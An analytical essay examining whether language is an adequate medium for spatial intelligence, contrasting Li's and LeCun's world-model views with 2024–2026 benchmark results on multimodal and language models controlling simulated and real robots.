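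Another version of the objection is that text consists of separate tokens, whereas video and actions are continuous. Vincent Sitzmann, an MIT professor, argues in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that language is therefore "the wrong language for embodied intelligence", meaning intelligence that acts through a body such as a robot's. This objection is weakened by how easily text can be made more precise. Digital cameras and physics programs also round continuous quantities to a limited number of digits, and they work well enough.

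Movement is a harder problem for text. Sending the whole scan ten times a second would take 600,000 tokens per second. A sensible system would send only what had changed, which might be very little in a quiet room. Even so, nobody would choose to guide a hand towards a moving object with lists of written numbers.

### Three targets

"Language" can mean ordinary speech and prose, text of any kind, or any system called a language model. The objection is much stronger against ordinary speech and prose than against the other two.

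Ordinary language is bad at describing irregular shapes and movements. In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that it is good at naming separate objects, their properties and their relations, but poor at describing things like the brushwork of a painting or the movements needed to surf a wave. They explain that people seldom notice this because listeners use their non-linguistic understanding of the world to fill in what the speaker left out. In "the box was in the pen", for example, the pen could be a writing instrument or a playpen, and a listener picks the right one by knowing how big such things are.

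A model trained only on text has never seen a pen of either kind, but it can learn that boxes don't fit inside writing instruments from the many sentences written by people who have. The third claim, that a model built on words inherits the loss, is too simple because a fact missing from one description may be recoverable from many others. How much a model recovers has to be measured and can't be deduced from the premises.

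The objection is much weaker against text in general. In a common file format for three-dimensional shapes, a triangle looks like this:

```
v 0 0 0
v 120 0 0
v 0 60 0
f 1 2 3
```

The first three lines give the corners, and the last joins them into a surface. With enough such lines, a file can describe a crumpled towel as closely as anyone likes. Marble's splats are also lists of numbers, so a text file could hold an entire Marble scene. Browning and LeCun say that the limits of language also apply to programming languages and symbolic logic. That can't be true of what symbols can record, since every digital image and recording is a string of symbols. It is more plausible as a claim about how well a reader can use them. Few people could look at 10,000 coordinates and see that the towel is about to slide off the chair, and a language model might not be able to either.

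World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) itself makes the best case for text. It compares three-dimensional representations to computer code. A model can produce a scene that a designer edits and a simulator runs, just as it can write a program that a person inspects and a computer runs. World Labs points out that hardly anyone asks a language model to sort a million numbers token by token, because it is better to have the model write a sorting program and run that. Likewise, a system that keeps the scene in an explicit form can save it, correct it and run it again. A network that only predicts the next video frame has no separate scene to edit, so it treats kicking a ball and deleting a wall as the same kind of input.

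With this comparison, World Labs may concede more than it intends. Code is text that language models are good at writing. If a scene can be written as code, a language model can write it and leave the exact geometry to other software, just as it can leave a long calculation to Python. World Labs fairly describes language as "an inefficient interchange format for geometry and constraints", but inefficiency is a practical problem and gives no reason to think that a language model could never work with space.

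The third target is the multimodal model, a language model that also takes in, and sometimes produces, images, video or other signals. This target matters most here because Google's Gemini is a multimodal model. Dean's prediction that general models will win out does not depend on a system limited to words, so the third claim does not apply to his position as it stands. Li grants that multimodal models have some basic spatial awareness, but in 2025 she argued against them on the evidence that they rarely beat chance at judging distance, orientation and size. That finding is about the models of that year and does not follow from any property of language.

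She also objects to how these models usually store images and video, which is as pieces arranged in a one- or two-dimensional sequence. She says this makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video. The same chair may appear in hundreds of frames, each time from another angle, and the model has to match all these pieces to one object. A three-dimensional representation of the scene would contain the chair only once, however often the camera passed it.

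Language is one-dimensional, but the type of network used for it may also work for space. Johnson told Latent Space that a transformer is by nature a model of sets, not sequences. Shuffling its input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way, unless each token carries a label that gives its position. For text, the label says how far along the token is, but an engineer could instead label each token with three coordinates in space. Li expected world models to need architectures that go beyond sequences, and Johnson replied that transformers had already solved that part of the problem.

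Images lose information too. A box 1 m tall at a distance of 2 m takes up as much of a photograph as a box 2 m tall at 4 m. People tell the two apart by using two eyes, moving around and knowing how big boxes usually are. Since people can learn about space by looking, losing information does not by itself make a channel inadequate. A channel is adequate if the learner can recover the information that the task requires.

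### A triangle and a cluttered room

An olympiad geometry problem requires very little information. In the theorem about the isosceles triangle, the only relevant fact is that AB = AC. The triangle's size, position and colour do not matter, and neither does the length of BC, because the proof has to work for every triangle with two equal sides. AlphaGeometry therefore needed only nine kinds of statement.

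Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug, and someone tells it that the mug is on the table behind the laptop. If the mug could be anywhere in an area of 50 by 30 cm, to the nearest centimetre, and its handle could point in any of 36 directions, that description fits 54,000 arrangements. A robot following a plan that suits one arrangement may knock over the laptop in another. The speaker could identify the arrangement with a few numbers, which would add about 16 bits of information. But it may also matter whether the mug is full, the handle is wet or the table wobbles, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

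Language suits geometry better than robotics because it leaves out detail. A mathematician needs only the stated relations, while a robot's success often depends on details that nobody thought to state. A gold medal in geometry is therefore good evidence that a model can draw conclusions from a spatial description, but poor evidence that it can produce the right description from camera images. Defending premise 5 requires evidence that a model can produce such descriptions.

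### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Li that language models are not enough, but for partly different reasons. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). He thinks they mainly lack the ability to predict what their actions will do. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A robot with such a model could imagine several ways of reaching for the mug and carry out the one with the best predicted result. LeCun also has a financial interest in this approach, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build these models.

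Li's main complaint is that words leave out too much, whereas LeCun thinks that pixels contain too much detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun discusses why he rejects the plan to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into squares and predicting them like words. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, so a model that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on it. For example, when a pan of water comes to the boil, we know that bubbles will appear, but not where each one will be.

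LeCun adds that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because there are finitely many, but cannot usefully do so for every possible video frame. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. This reason is weaker, because the number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical, and language models handle that by generating one token at a time. LeCun replies that the same approach doesn't work very well for video, but this describes only the methods tried so far.

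LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what it observes into a more abstract representation, and a second network predicts the next representation without reproducing the image. Because the two networks train together, the encoder can learn to drop whatever the second one cannot predict. But it could also drop everything and give the same output for every input, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. He compares a good representation to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule.

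On this view losing information is often useful, so LeCun has to show that language loses the wrong information. That seems reasonable for picking up a mug, since people developed words to talk to each other and not to control their fingers, but it is less convincing for mathematics. LeCun also argues that the search for a solution should take place in an abstract, continuous space rather than in language, because that is how people think. Searching in language may be inefficient, but models that reasoned this way have solved whole olympiads, so it is clearly good enough for proofs.

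LeCun's argument also counts against some systems that Li considers world models, because a network that generates realistic video has to produce all the details he wants to ignore. Li wants a world model to be able to output an explicit scene that people and programs can use, and she defended this kind of 3D generation in an interview covered in TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*. The critics of language models therefore agree much more about what is wrong with language than about what should replace it. In September 2026, the field still had no established recipe for building world models, according to TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026).

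### Whether the objection favours hand-built systems

Even if language describes space poorly, hand-built systems are not necessarily better. Browning and LeCun make the same criticism of older symbolic AI, which stored knowledge as a huge database of sentences that people connected by hand. A geometry engine like AlphaGeometry's works on short formal statements, which leave out even more of the physical world than prose does.

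The replacements that Li and LeCun propose mostly learn from data. World Labs divides them into three kinds according to what they produce.

| Kind | What it produces | Example | Main weakness, according to World Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | What a viewer would see | Google's Genie 3 | A scene can look right but fall apart when someone moves through it |
| Simulator | The state of the world, including shapes and how they behave | A physics engine | Suitable 3D data is scarce, and simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones |
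| Planner | Actions | A model that controls a robot | Most demonstrations take place in tightly constrained laboratory setups |

People do build some of the parts by hand. One is the physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide using rules that people wrote, such as Newton's laws. So that a physics engine can use its scenes, Marble produces a collision mesh along with its splats. The mesh is a simplified surface, made of flat pieces, that the engine uses to detect when two objects touch. People designed the format and the engine, but a learned model supplies the shape of each room. World Labs expects this mixture to last, with learned parts for perception and reasoning and separate components where "rules matter". The arrangement resembles a language model that writes code and uses an interpreter to run it. It keeps some general hand-built tools, but gives little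 reason to build a specialised reasoner for each domain.

Johnson also sees physics engines as a source of training data. He told Latent Space that nobody would need a learned world model if the engines were perfect. They are not, but a network trained on their data can learn some of their physics, much as AlphaGeometry's network learned geometry from its engine. Developers might then need an engine to train a world model but not to run it.

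Moving from words to pixels or splats does not guarantee that a model learns any physics. One of the hosts asked whether Marble knows what holds up the stone arches it generates, and Li was sure that it doesn't understand them in the human sense. Johnson said that this is fine for a film backdrop but not for an architect who means to build the arch. Li also guessed that a language model with enough data on planets could predict their orbits without arriving at F = ma. Johnson thought that finding such laws depends on forming theories and testing them against the world, and that this is largely separate from whether a model works with language or space. If so, part of the apparent weakness of language comes from learning from recorded data, and many world models share that weakness.

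The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, makes a version of the objection that does favour built-in structure. He points out that mice find their way around and handle objects without language and with very little experience. He concludes that brains are built from the start to model the world, and that AI should be too. In his approach, a language model only translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which represents many possible worlds and how likely each one is. If told that a mug is near the edge of a table, such a system could consider many positions that fit the description and calculate how often a nudge would knock the mug to the floor. The system is neurosymbolic because a neural network handles the language and explicit programs do the reasoning. Tenenbaum says researchers have so far built only small prototypes.

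Li's preference for three-dimensional primitives is also a mild form of the built-in structure Sutton warned against. But her long-term aim is closer to Dean's than it might seem from their dispute. World Labs describes the logical endpoint as one foundation model that can render a scene, simulate it and plan actions in it. Johnson also hopes for a single model, and both he and Li expect language to remain part of such systems. They disagree with Dean mainly about what a general model has to learn from and what form its knowledge should take.

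## How language models perform on space and robots

In a 2024 test that Fei-Fei Li helped design, the best multimodal model was better at judging distance, orientation and size than she suggested in 2025, when she claimed that such models rarely beat chance. By late 2026, general language models could make a simulated humanoid robot play a tune and carry out some household tasks. They were still slow and unreliable with robots, and longer reasoning helped them much less than it does in mathematics.

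### Answering questions about a room

VSI-Bench, the test that Li worked on, has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Thinking in Space*). A model might watch a video of an apartment and then have to say how many metres the keyboard is from the television. Other questions ask for the size of an object or a room, the number of cabinets, the direction of one object from another, the turns on a route, or the order in which things appeared.

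A numerical answer earns a tenth of the credit for each of ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, that it stays within. If the true distance is 5 m and the model's answer is 4.4 m, the error is 12%. That is within eight of the limits, so the answer scores 80%.

People averaged 79% on a sample of the questions, 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Seven of the 12 open models scored below the chance baseline, but Gemini scored well above it. Gemini came close to human level on distances and room sizes, which people also find hard to estimate. People did far better than Gemini on questions about layout and order, scoring between 94% and 100%. Li's claim therefore fits many of the weaker models of 2024 but not the best one, which was relatively strong on distance and size.

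Most of Gemini's mistakes came after it had recognised the objects. Yang and colleagues examined 163 wrong answers and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning. In one video, the camera pans right from a bed to a window. The question involved a route from the door to the bed, which required a left turn, but Gemini answered that the turn was to the right. It followed the camera's movement instead of working out the layout of the room.

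Reasoning in words lowered the scores. Telling Gemini to think step by step lowered its average by about 4%, as did having it draft and compare several plans. Taking a majority vote over five chains of thought lowered it by 1.1%. Scores on questions about the size of objects and rooms fell by 8% to 21%. The step-by-step instruction slightly improved Gemini's score on a general video test, so the harm seems specific to spatial questions.

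Drawing a map did help Gemini compare distances. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 56% when it first placed the objects on a 10 by 10 grid. With a correct map, accuracy reached 66%, and with a correct map on a finer grid, 78%. These percentages are all even, as they would be if the test had 50 questions, so the gain from the model's own map may be only five more right answers.

The map is itself text, a list of grid positions such as "sofa (2, 7), television (8, 7)", although Yang and colleagues treat it as visual thinking, in contrast to reasoning in language. The result is therefore evidence against reasoning in ordinary prose, not against reasoning in text in general.

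### Whether longer reasoning helps

Gemini 1.5 Pro predates models trained to reason at length, so its results are weak evidence about longer reasoning today. More recently, in *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic gave twelve language models control of various robots, mostly in simulation, and varied how much some of the models could reason before acting.

| Task | Effect of more reasoning |
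|---|---|
| Writing code to balance a pendulum or control a simple hopping robot | Newer models did worse, and older ones changed little |
| Making a legged robot stand or balance | Only GPT-5.4 gained significantly |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | No major difference for Claude models, and some harm overall |
| Steering a four-legged robot that already knows how to walk | Little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but a clear gain for Claude Mythos Preview |

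The steering test combined eleven exercises, such as finding a hidden ball or getting through a maze, into a score out of 100. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it reasoned a lot or not at all. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, rose from 40.2 at its lowest adaptive setting to 54.1 at its highest. That gain slightly overstates the benefit of longer reasoning, because the lowest adaptive setting did worse than every other setting on almost every model. With a fixed budget of 20,000 tokens, Mythos Preview scored 49.

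Slowness cannot explain all of these results. When models controlled the legged robots' joints directly, the simulator paused during their reasoning, yet extra reasoning still helped most models little. Berman and colleagues suspect that planning interferes with quick reactions.

Another likely reason is that the models lacked information that more thinking could not supply. Giving a model the robot's heading in degrees improved navigation in every configuration. On a set of ten tasks with the robot arm, Mythos Preview's success rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image and get the object and distance at that point. An olympiad solver never lacks facts in this way, but a model that misjudges the robot's heading starts from a false premise, and longer reasoning may only build on it.

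Missing information explains only part of the difficulty. In one exercise, models received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all their movement commands in advance, without a camera. They generally struggled at first, even though the map showed them everything they needed. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and Opus models improved more gradually. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs.

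The gains from longer reasoning in mathematics mostly did not carry over to space and robots, which is a problem for premise 5. On robot tasks, Berman and colleagues found that most of the progress between model generations came from improvements in other skills, such as vision, numerical consistency and understanding of three-dimensional space. Mythos Preview's results may be an early sign that stronger models will make better use of extra reasoning, but they come from one model on one set of exercises.

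### Controlling a robot

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how much of the work another program does. Berman and colleagues first had models move a robot arm directly, in simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received new images and gripper readings. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Controlling a humanoid's joints was harder still, and no model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

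The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every pair did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview, for instance, too often overruled proposals that would have worked. The language models were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, where the strongest ones had some success.

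Two months later, in *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) listed the usual objections to controlling robots with language models: the models respond too slowly, have poor spatial intelligence and do not understand physical causes well enough. The essay cites Li for the second objection and LeCun for the third. Isola thought these limits were "starting to melt away" with newer models, but added that robots run by language models were "still far less performant than dedicated solutions".

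Isola expects general models to matter even if they don't outperform dedicated ones. Engineers have to do a lot of work to adapt a dedicated system to each type of robot. A general model running in a data centre could control any connected machine whose sensors and motors it can access, perhaps after only a software update. Tay also complains about endless specialised systems, but Isola's argument is about how quickly a technology spreads, not how well it works.

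A humanoid test in November 2026 gave the clearest evidence of what the newer models can do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as the melody in the toy piano task.

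GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode with the toy piano, with an abacus where it had to add a number, and with a part it had to fit to a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes.

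Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The laundry result fits the earlier point that crumpled cloth is hard to describe. But dishes have simple shapes, so gripping and placing objects with these hands may be as difficult as representing them.

One model built on language can find the right piano key in a new room and press it with a robot's finger, so it is hard to maintain the strong objection that such models cannot handle space. The weaker objection, that they handle some kinds of physical task badly, is still well supported.

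### Comparison with a specialised model

In the same month, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot used the model in a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success.

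This 96% and Astra's 61% come from tests that have almost nothing in common, so comparing them doesn't show that specialised models are much better.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated Unitree G1 | Real Apptronik Apollo 2 |
| Tasks | Ten, with new scenes each time | One, repeated |
| Preparation | Five practice episodes per task | A few weeks of further training |
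| Control | One language model that writes code | One model tracks the workflow, and another moves the arms and hands |
| Number of attempts | 100 | Not disclosed |
| Success | 61% | 96% |

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved greatly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly on the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is impressive because robots often do worse outside the laboratory.

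Choosing different tasks would reverse the ranking, but the comparison would be just as misleading. Astra had a perfect record on three of its manipulation tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports Gemini Robotics 2.5's success rates on three other tasks as 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0%, 29% and 0% for the earlier model.

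A factory may also find 96% too low. If that is the success rate for each bracket, and errors are independent, the robot will get ten brackets in a row right only about two-thirds of the time.

Tests that give both kinds of model the same tasks are more informative. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports the results of one such test, held in October 2026 on RoboColiseum, a simulated test platform. Four general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored well above the robot-specific models at following instructions and at spatial understanding. On general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four scored below a specialised model called Paimon. The general models were thus strong at spatial understanding and weaker at physical skill, which is nearly the opposite of what Li's objection would predict.

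By late November, general models had taken the lead in a broader ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground sells evaluations, so it has some interest in reporting exciting results. Still, Isola's September statement that dedicated systems perform much better no longer holds for the tasks in this index. It may well hold for a factory where speed and cost matter, which the index does not measure.

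### Speed and reliability

Of the old objections, speed is the hardest to answer. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 commands per second. Language models without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 per second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning budget, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn. By comparison, a cup falling from a 75 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Longer reasoning therefore creates a problem in the physical world that it doesn't create in an olympiad, where the question stays the same while the model thinks.

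A model can get around this by writing a program in advance to do the reacting. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote Python controllers that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, the length of the test. The model does its slow reasoning beforehand, and an interpreter then runs the program quickly and exactly. The Artificial Analysis test also let the models write and reuse code. Such successes suggest that a model can replace a hand-built controller for some jobs but, as in mathematics, they don't show that it can do without symbolic programs.

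Language models still fall well short on real robots. Playground reports that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, while a single attempt averaged about 3 minutes and $12. Playground calculates that the model would complete nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September. This forecast deserves little weight because it extends less than three months of unusually fast progress over a whole year.

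Precise movement also depends on feedback and memory. In a RoboColiseum experiment, GPT-6 Astra's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% when it was no longer told how far each movement had missed its target, and its average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, the model put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

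Berman and colleagues saw similar problems on a real four-legged robot. They asked several models to walk it once around an office hallway, and every model failed. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others acted as if they had already turned into it. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. These models were older than the ones that led the November rankings, so newer ones may do better. But tests in a simulated kitchen might never reveal some of the ways a robot can misread a scene.

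### Whether words or visual training do the work

Even when a multimodal model succeeds, it is unclear how much of its success comes from language. To investigate this, Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images in the arm tests with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble reading spatial details from pictures. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's performance dropped more. For these newer models, the images contained useful information that the descriptions left out.

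This supports Li's view that words lose spatial detail, although a better description might have lost less. But the newer models could get some of that detail from the images, so the loss matters less for them.

Words can still add information that images don't provide. In the RoboColiseum tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model could evidently find the handles and move the hands to them, but it had not inferred that it should lift the pot that way.

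Specialised robots can do some tasks with cameras alone that were expected to require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he had expected this of inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, but the company Physical Intelligence did both without touch sensing. Training requires a person to operate the robot remotely through the same task hundreds of times. A model learns from the recordings, so nobody has to describe in words how hard to press the knife.

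The leading general models may also have been trained for robots. Playground found that language models that are better at coding are usually better with robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes that laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robots, but its public data cannot confirm this. If they have, Astra's success in the humanoid test is weaker evidence that skill with words and code carries over to the physical world without such training.

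Such training is consistent with what Dean told Latent Space, that a very good robotics model needs further training on robot data, starting from a general model. On this view, the general method of training one large network carries over from mathematics, but much of the physical skill still has to come from robot data. That claim is more modest than premise 5, and the 2026 results fit it better.
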